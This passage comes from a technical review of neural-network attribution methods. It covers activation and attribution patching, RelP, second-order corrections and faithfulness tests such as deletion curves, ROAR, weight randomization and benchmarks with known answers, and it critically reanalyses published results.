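These results may be unreliable. Guo and colleagues define an attribution as a number between 0 and 1, which can't represent negative evidence, and converting scores to this range may affect some methods more than others. Their tables also appear to contain errors. The detailed results for two different image tasks are identical. On a transformer that sorts news articles by topic, IG and DeepLIFT tie with an average rank of 5.9, but IG's scores match those of the plain gradient to three decimals on nine of the ten measures. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree that closely, so the tie is weak evidence that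 DeepLIFT now performs as well as IG.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also apply LRP to transformers outside language, using models that take the activity of a cell's genes as input. They train a linear classifier on each model's final layer to predict cell type, then use LRP to trace the classifier's score back to the genes and check whether those with the highest relevance are known markers of that cell type. LRP ranks the markers far higher than ranking by gene activity does, with several models and for both blood and brain cells.

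Some marker genes belong to two closely related cell types. The study splits the relevance of these genes into a part that depends on the other genes in the cell and a part that does not. The second part is close to zero, so nearly all their relevance comes from interactions with other genes, which a single number per gene cannot describe.

In a second experiment, the same study trains a model on simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which gene regulates which. The model predicts what happens when someone perturbs a gene. LRP recovers some of the regulatory links, but about as well as reading off which genes the model predicts will change. When only a few links are known in advance, as in real biology, LRP's results match the known links no better than they match randomly rewired networks in which each gene keeps its number of links. Both experiments test the model and the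 attribution method together, so if LRP misses a marker gene, the reason may be that the model didn't use it.

### Patching internal components

Researchers who study language models often want to attribute an output to the parts inside the network instead of the input words. Their usual test is activation patching. Suppose a model reads "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to" and should continue with "Tom". A second prompt has the two names swapped. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then runs the first again with the activation of one component replaced by its activation from the second. The effect is the change in some measure L of the output, such as the score of "Tom" minus the score of "Anna":

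c = L(first run with a replaced by a′) − L(first run)

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the two prompts. This is Occlusion-1 applied to internal components, with the second prompt as the baseline. Like Occlusion-1, it takes a lot of compute, because every component needs its own forward pass and a model may have thousands of attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and millions of neurons.

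Attribution patching estimates the effect with a gradient:

ĉ = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

One backward pass gives this estimate for all components. It is the counterpart of Gradient × Input and, like it, can be inaccurate when the function saturates. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − a), patching a from 2 to 0 changes the output by −1, but the estimate is 0. Patching a from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the estimate is 2.

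The natural remedy is to average gradients, as IG does. For a single component, this means moving its activation from a to a′ in m small steps while holding the rest of the input fixed. By completeness, the result converges to the exact patching effect as m grows. But it takes m forward and backward passes per component, which is more than exact patching takes.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) avoids this extra computation by varying only the network's input. It moves from one prompt's embeddings to the other's in m steps, averages the gradient at each internal connection over those steps, and multiplies each average by the change in the activation that the connection carries.

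| Method | Counterpart for input features | Passes for n components |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Occlusion-1 | n + 2 forward |
| Attribution patching | Gradient × Input | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| IG for each component | Integrated Gradients | about m · n forward and backward |
| EAP-IG | Integrated Gradients | about m forward and backward |
| RelP | LRP | 2 forward, 1 backward |

EAP-IG does not converge to activation patching, because all the components change together along its path. Suppose L = a · b, with both activations equal to 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Patching a alone changes L by −1, which attribution patching estimates exactly. EAP-IG gives −½, because the gradient with respect to a is b, which averages ½ as it falls from 1 to 0 along the path. EAP-IG splits the joint effect between a and b, as IG does for input features, while activation patching attributes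 all of it to each, so a difference between the two methods is not always an error.

### RelP

Relevance patching (RelP) uses the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the multiplier that LRP computes on its backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Anna and Tom. They patched the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP layers, and the residual stream, which is the running vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. The table gives the Pearson correlation with activation patching, rounded to two decimals, for attribution patching and then for RelP.

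| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
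| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, often by a wide margin and without extra computation. Its correlations are lowest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so good results on small models may not hold at scale. RelP uses the ordinary gradient for attention, so the improvement cannot come from how it treats attention. Normalization is a likelier source. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and is a coauthor of the paper, had already blamed normalization for that method's poor estimates in the residual stream.

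RelP's strong performance is a little surprising, because LRP's rules divide up a whole score, in effect comparing it with zero, while patching compares two prompts. If a patch lowers both factors of a gate from 1 to 0.9, their product falls by 0.19. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, but the half rule predicts only 0.1. If the patch lowered both factors to zero, the half rule would be exactly right and the gradient would predict twice the actual fall. Since correlations ignore scale, RelP's estimates may be less accurate in size than in order. DeepLIFT's ratio seems the more natural choice for activation functions because it uses both runs.

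Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with IG on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used each method to select a circuit, a small set of features meant to produce the behaviour on their own. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers then measured how much of the model's performance survived when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. RelP's circuits did about as well as those from IG with 10 steps, and about 100 features accounted for most of the performance with either method. This supports RelP as a replacement for IG that finds circuits with less computation, at least in one small model without gates. It doesn't show that the two methods give the same attributions, because the test depends only on which features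 pass a threshold.

### When the gradient estimate fails

The accuracy of attribution patching can depend heavily on the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or deleting all of it, and patched the layers that generate the robot's movements. They estimated the effects on 10,000 recorded steps and checked some of the layers with activation patching.

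Attribution patching's estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 with the true effects for the model GR00T N1.7, but 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, for π0.5. The worst errors came from reversed directions. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were negative and ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251 but barely changed the Pearson correlation.

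Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the many layers between the patch and the output, and that reversed directions may push some layers past a threshold. The number of layers cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimate works well in GR00T N1.7, whose movement module has 32 layers. The two models also feed the instruction into that module differently, but they differ in too many other ways to tell whether this matters. Anyone using attribution patching on a new model should first check some of the estimates with activation patching.

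### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict and repair these errors. With δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation, the next term in the Taylor expansion of the effect is

½ · δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the activation. A program can compute this term without constructing H, by differentiating the gradient once more in the direction δ.

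They find that the error depends on the curvature of the whole network after the patch and hardly at all on the curvature of the patched unit. The two curvatures differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the unit's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

The correction can overshoot when the patch is large. For L = 1 − e⁻ᵃ and a patch from 0 to 3, the true effect is 0.95. Attribution patching gives 3, and the corrected estimate is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which is further off. Zhang and Wang therefore split the patch into several steps and correct each one. Five steps give 0.88 in this example.

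They measured the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows five of their fourteen combinations of model and task. The name task is the one with Anna and Tom. In the fact task, the model has to complete a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | IG, 10 steps |
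|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The one-step correction reduced the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of the 14 cases and more than doubled it in the other. With five steps, the correction was about as accurate as IG. The correction also changed which components looked important. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

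The last two rows are puzzling because IG applied to one component should converge to the exact effect, yet on the fact task it removes almost none of the error. On the name task, Pythia-410M's error was 17.3% with 10 steps and, going by the reported differences, about 18.5% with 35. If more steps do not help, much of the remaining error probably comes from something other than approximating the integral.

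Zhang and Wang present their method as the only second-order correction that is feasible on models with 8 billion parameters or more, and estimate that IG would take about 25 days of GPU time per task. But by their own count, ten-step IG needs 10 backward passes per head, the same as the five-step correction, which they ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The correction also has no obvious advantage in accuracy for the same computation. In the example above, averaging the gradients at the midpoints of ten equal steps gives 0.947, closer to the true 0.950 than the 0.88 from five corrected steps.

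They also propose a reliability score to find the components that need correcting, defined as the size of the one-step correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had such large errors. Computing the score requires the one-step correction, so flagging saves compute only if it is followed by a step that takes more compute than that correction.

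Exact patching is a good candidate for that step. It takes one forward pass per component, whereas even the one-step correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes. For a short list of doubtful components, measuring the effect therefore takes less compute than estimating it more carefully, so the paper's most useful result may be its diagnosis of where the errors come from.

### SHAP, Integrated Gradients and steering

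Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between two attribution methods is a sign that both are right, using GPT-2 Small and sentences from film reviews. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative from 116 features of a sparse autoencoder on the model's seventh layer. They attributed the probe's output to these features with several methods. Then they steered GPT-2, increasing one feature at a time inside the model, and measured the change in its score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

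The rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the steering effects was 0.279 for SHAP, 0.278 for IG and 0.197 for Gradient × Input. SHAP and IG correlated much more strongly with each other (0.617), as did IG and Gradient × Input (0.804). None of the methods predicted the direction of the steering effects better than chance. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

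That conclusion is right, and the agreement is even less informative than it looks. Their SHAP values come from DeepSHAP, with 100 training examples as baselines. Because the probe has one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT equals IG for any given baseline. DeepSHAP is therefore IG averaged over 100 baselines, while their IG uses a single baseline, the mean of the same 100 examples. Apart from a small integration error, the two methods differ only in how they use the baselines. This difference lowered the correlation between them to 0.617, yet their scores against steering were almost identical.

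The low correlation with steering is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because the attributions explain the probe, while the steering effects were measured in GPT-2, which may use the features differently. For a linear probe, SHAP, IG and Gradient × Input give identical, exact attributions, but the correlation of these attributions with the steering effects was still only 0.256. A better attribution method could not have raised that figure, so much of the gap must come from the difference between the probe and GPT-2, or from how the study measured the effects.

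Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word, attributions for the linear probe scored 0.79 at picking out the features whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline may also contribute to the low score. Most features are inactive in most sentences, so a feature that the deletion has switched off is close to its average value and gets almost no attribution.

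## Tests of whether attributions reflect the model

Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong about the network, so researchers also test faithfulness directly. They remove the features a method ranks highest, retrain the network without those features, randomize the network's weights, or use a task whose correct attributions they already know.

### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

Removal is the oldest of these tests. The 2015 paper that introduced LRP used an early version, pixel flipping, on handwritten digits. The tester removes features in order of attribution, highest first, as Ancona and colleagues did with the handwritten zero. The model's scores after each step form a deletion curve, and a small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell early. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is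 good.

Only the order of the attributions affects these curves. A method that gives three features 3, 2 and 1 does exactly as well as one that gives them 300, 2 and 1. The two curves can also favour different orders. Consider the function

0.6 · x₁ + 0.8 · x₂ · x₃

with every feature at 1 and a zero baseline. Removing x₂ lowers the output from 1.4 to 0.6, while removing x₁ lowers it only to 0.8, so the best deletion order starts with x₂ or x₃. But adding x₂ to the baseline does nothing while x₃ is missing, so the best insertion order starts with x₁. No single ranking is best on both curves.

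Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the size of the attributions as well as their order. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the predicted effect with the actual one:

Infidelity = average over I of ( Σᵢ Iᵢmᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − I)] )²

Here mᵢ is the attribution per unit of change, Rᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the change moves a random set T of features to their baseline values, the first term is the sum of the attributions in T. Infidelity is then zero exactly when the attributions satisfy the Sensitivity-n equation for every set T that can be drawn. Unlike the correlation in the 2018 experiments, infidelity also penalises errors of scale and added constants.

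The choice of sets still largely determines which method scores better. In the saturating example from the first section, removing either feature alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 1. IG's attributions of ½ and ½ are wrong by ½ for each single removal and right for the pair, so the average squared error over the three sets is 1/6. Gradient × Input gives 0 and 0, which is right for the single removals and wrong by 1 for the pair, so its average is 1/3. Attributions of ⅓ and ⅓ give the lowest possible average, 1/9, but violate completeness. If the test removed only one feature at a time, Gradient × Input would get a perfect score and IG would not.

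### Unfamiliar inputs and random comparisons

Part of the drop in these tests may occur because the altered inputs are unlike the training data. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided ImageNet photographs into patches and blanked the patch whose removal did the most damage. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. They then fine-tuned the network on photographs, half of which had a random patch missing, and repeated the test. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning reduced the drop by about a third, probably because missing patches were now familiar, although it may also have taught the network to rely less on any one patch.

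Language models raise the same problem, since a review with most of its words deleted is no longer normal text. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, removed words in two ways and compared each explanation with random choices of words. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest and either delete the others or replace them with tokens from other examples. The share of the original prediction that survives is

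(score with the kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with the full input − score with empty input)

They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of random sets it beats, so an uninformative explanation should win about half the time.

The comparison with random deletion matters because deleting most of a text usually harms the prediction, whichever words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients as explanations for seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In one example, the gradient ranked "a" above "gorgeous" in a film review. Basu and Chakraborty describe the explanations in these 18 cases as worse than random, which is a little strong for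 a rate such as 49.6%, and only two of the rates were below 40%.

How words were removed could change which attribution method scored higher. When Llama 3.2 classified whether one sentence followed from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The gradient's win rate was about 83% or 84% with both, so it scored slightly below attention with deletion and far above it with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty sensibly recommend reporting both. They did not test IG, DeepLIFT or LRP, so their results are more a warning about removal tests than evidence for or against those methods.

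They also found no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked as important. An explanation that looks reasonable to a person is therefore no more likely to pass this test.

### Removal with retraining

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to try to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They computed attributions for every image in a dataset, replaced the highest-ranked pixels, a fixed share of each image, with an uninformative colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. The new network had seen such images in training, so any loss of accuracy should come from missing information. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than when the pixels are chosen at random.

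IG failed this test, because removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image, did beat random rankings. Random removal should have been easy to beat, since a network trained on ImageNet with a random 90% of the pixels missing still classified about 64% of the images correctly, compared with 77% for intact images. IG probably failed partly because its high attributions are scattered over the image, so the new network can recover much of the lost information from neighbouring pixels.

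The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model. Suppose two features are identical copies, and the original network uses only the first. The correct attributions give all the credit to the first. But if that feature is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so ROAR scores the correct attributions as worthless. ROAR can help in choosing features for a new model, because it measures how much a new network needs the removed features, but it doesn't show which features the existing network used.

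Hesse and colleagues add that every attribution method gets its own retrained network, so the comparison between methods isn't quite fair. The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, so a good method scores poorly.

Their own procedure avoids both problems by blanking patches at random during fine-tuning. The position of the missing patches is independent of the image, so it contains no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network can be used for all the methods. The fine-tuned network still differs from the original, but it is fairly close. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 for two separately trained architectures.

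F-Fidelity, a 2025 method, also fine-tunes the model to accept altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests how the model would behave after fine-tuning, which the model people use has not had. They prefer to leave the model unchanged and make the altered inputs more natural. This is better for auditing a deployed model, but their replacement words can still form sentences that no one would write.

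### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the new attribution map with the original at each stage. They reported in a workshop paper that the maps of several methods hardly changed. For IG on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between the new and original maps stayed near 1.

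Sundararajan and Taly, in *A Note About* (2018), traced this result to how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline IG gives all of them exactly zero, whatever the weights are. After taking absolute values, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which raises the rank correlation. In a simulation with random positive numbers, setting the same half of the positions to zero in both sets raised the correlation above 0.8.

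When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 as they randomized the network. When they took absolute values and left out the black pixels, it fell sharply as soon as they randomized the output layer, then settled at about 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the input, because bright pixels tend to get large attributions in both maps. Two sets of random numbers multiplied by the same digit had an average correlation of 0.424.

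The reply explains the numbers, but part of the original concern remains. IG's map of a random network still shows the outline of the digit, because only the pen strokes can receive attribution, and a viewer may therefore think the network recognises the digit. Sundararajan and Taly propose showing positive and negative attributions separately. Whole strokes then have the same sign on the trained network but break up into disconnected pieces on a random one. They examined only IG on MNIST, and agree that visualizations need more work.

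*Playing the network backward*, which compares many methods on ImageNet classifiers, repeated the test in 2026. The table shows the rank correlation between the absolute attributions of the trained network and those of a copy with random weights in all its convolutional and linear layers.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 |
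| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ε-LRP | 0.34 | 0.25 |

All four methods lose most of the original ranking. The plain gradient loses the most, which fits Sundararajan and Taly's explanation, since it is the only one of the four that does not include the pixel values as a factor. Because IG, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP all include that factor, the differences between them are hard to interpret.

The measure of similarity still matters a great deal. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's maps had a rank correlation of only 0.08 but a correlation of 0.87 on a measure that compares edge directions. KernelSHAP was attributing to segments of neighbouring pixels, whose boundaries come from the photograph and are therefore the same for both networks. *Playing the network backward* also cites a 2023 objection by Binder and colleagues, who showed that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because the structure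 of the input survives the randomization.

The test can detect a method that ignores the network's weights, but it can't show that a method uses them correctly. For example, a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and returned its output as attributions would pass perfectly.

### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by using a task for which they know the correct attributions in advance. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, designed one for geoscientists, who use networks to find patterns such as weather fronts in maps. The images contain circular and square frames, and a convolutional network has to decide which kind covers more area. For the "square" class, each pixel of a square frame should therefore get a positive attribution, each pixel of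 a circular frame a negative one of the same size, and the background zero. The network trained on 450,000 images and reached an accuracy above 99%.

| Method | Correlation with the known answer, in the worked examples |
|---|---|
| LRP, two rules combined | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Gradient × Input, identical here to basic LRP | 0.5–0.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

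The combined version of LRP uses the basic rule in the dense layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that counts only positive contributions. Mamalakis and colleagues report that this version also did best over many other images. The last method in the table did badly because it gives every frame the same sign. DeepLIFT was not in the comparison, though DeepSHAP is closely related to it.

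The combined rule may lead partly because of how the task is designed. The known answer gives every pixel of a frame the same credit, which favours methods that produce smooth maps. But the network may rely mostly on corners, as with the shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, and high accuracy does not rule this out. The hand-built networks of *AttributionLab* are safer because their weights guarantee how they compute their answers.

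In a second experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the biases of the first layer so that the network's outputs stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient × Input, IG with a zero baseline and most versions of LRP assigned the frames zero attribution. Moving IG's baseline from 0 to −1 easily fixes this, because the path then passes through the same network states as before and the attributions are unchanged. Gradient × Input and basic LRP have no adjustable baseline, so a user would have to shift the data back.

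*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) measures how much each part of a bird affects a trained network's output, rather than assuming it. The dataset has 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers remove a part and measure the drop in the network's score for the correct species. The training data also includes birds with missing parts, so the test images are not unlike those used in training.

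The table shows the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, between these drops and each method's attributions for the parts. The overall score, from 0 to 1, also covers whether a method finds all the relevant parts and whether its map changes appropriately with the species being explained.

| Network | Method | Correlation with the effects of parts | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
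| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | Gradient × Input | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient × Input | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 without biases | Both (identical) | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Gradient × Input | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | LRP adapted to transformers | 0.48 | 0.86 |

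IG beats Gradient × Input by a large margin in overall score on every network with biases. On the network without biases (fifth row), Gradient × Input equals IG and scores 0.79 overall, close to IG's 0.81 on the ordinary ResNet-50. This difference may be noise, since training the same network twice can change the overall score by up to 0.04. At least on this task, removing the biases made Gradient × Input, which needs only one pass, roughly as good as IG on the ordinary network.

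The correlations are low even for the better methods, although each bird has only five parts to rank. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods are good at finding the important areas but poor at estimating how important each one is. They also acknowledge that one number per part may be too simple a description of what the network does.

Their 2024 benchmark applies the same idea to real photographs. Using the network fine-tuned on images with missing patches, it deletes each of an image's 16 patches in turn and correlates the drops in the class score with the attributions summed within each patch. Of the general-purpose methods tested on a ResNet-50, IG with a random-noise baseline scored highest, at only 0.25. It beat IG with a zero baseline, even though the deleted patches were also set to zero. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the same version of IG tied for first place with the adapted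 LRP. The 23 methods did not include DeepLIFT.

A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean the attributions are wrong. The test removes one patch at a time, so, like Sensitivity-1, it favours occlusion and penalises methods that give credit to redundant patches. Hesse and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to simplify a network into separate contributions.

Networks whose patches interact less should therefore score higher. The result for BagNet-33, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, fits this well, with a score of 0.797. Removing the normalization layers from the ResNet-50 raised the scores of all the methods tested, and removing the remaining biases raised nearly all of them again. The network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.1% and then to 73.3%.

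For almost every method, attributions for the logits scored better than attributions for the probabilities, partly because the benchmark measures the drop in the logit.

### When methods and tests disagree

Attribution methods often explain the same prediction quite differently. In 2022 Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem and measured it for six methods on four tasks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

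Some of this disagreement is legitimate. The six methods included the plain gradient as well as IG and Gradient × Input, and gradients and contributions can correctly rank features in opposite orders, as in the investment example. The methods disagree because they define contribution differently, so a low correlation doesn't show that any of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey consider disagreement mathematically unavoidable because of the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, but that theorem limits what users can infer from attributions, not whether methods agree.

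The tests disagree as well. *Playing the network backward* scored IG and DeepLIFT side by side on 565 ImageNet photographs. One test removes pixels in order of their absolute attribution and averages the class score over roughly the first fifth of the removals. Another checks how often the pixel with the largest attribution lies on the object. These are the results for VGG-16:

| Method | Average score during removal (lower is better) | Largest attribution on the object |
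|---|---|---|
| ε-LRP, with ε = 0.5 | 8.61 | 83.2% |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 9.32 | 70.1% |
| Plain gradient | 10.96 | 73.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.89 | 77.0% |

On VGG-16, DeepLIFT came second in the removal test and last in the object test, and IG did the reverse. On ResNet-50, DeepLIFT beat IG in both, scoring 5.29 against about 5.8 in the removal test (lower is better) and 72.7% against 63.5% in the object test. ε-LRP came first in both tests on VGG-16, but it had also retained the most structure on that network when the weights were randomized, which counts against a method in that test.

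The object test doesn't really test faithfulness, since a network may rely on the background. The removal test may put IG at a disadvantage because it replaces pixels with the image's average colour, while IG used a black baseline, and because it ignores signs, so it removes pixels that lowered the score along with those that raised it. Hesse and colleagues had found that ignoring signs can change the ranking. In their deletion test, absolute values did better than signed ones when they computed the attributions once, for the intact image. When they recomputed them after each step, the signed versions of IG and Gradient × Input moved to the top.

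To choose the number of integration points for IG, *Playing the network backward* tried 20, 50, 100 and 300 on 50 other photographs. On VGG-16, 20 points did best on all three of its removal measures, although more points normally bring the sum closer to the true integral. The differences may have been small, but this is another reason for caution, because more accurate IG attributions don't guarantee a better score.

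The same is true of a method that imitates IG. In the removal test on VGG-16, a method that reproduced IG's attributions exactly in one pass would have scored 11.89. DeepLIFT scored better because its attributions differed from IG's.
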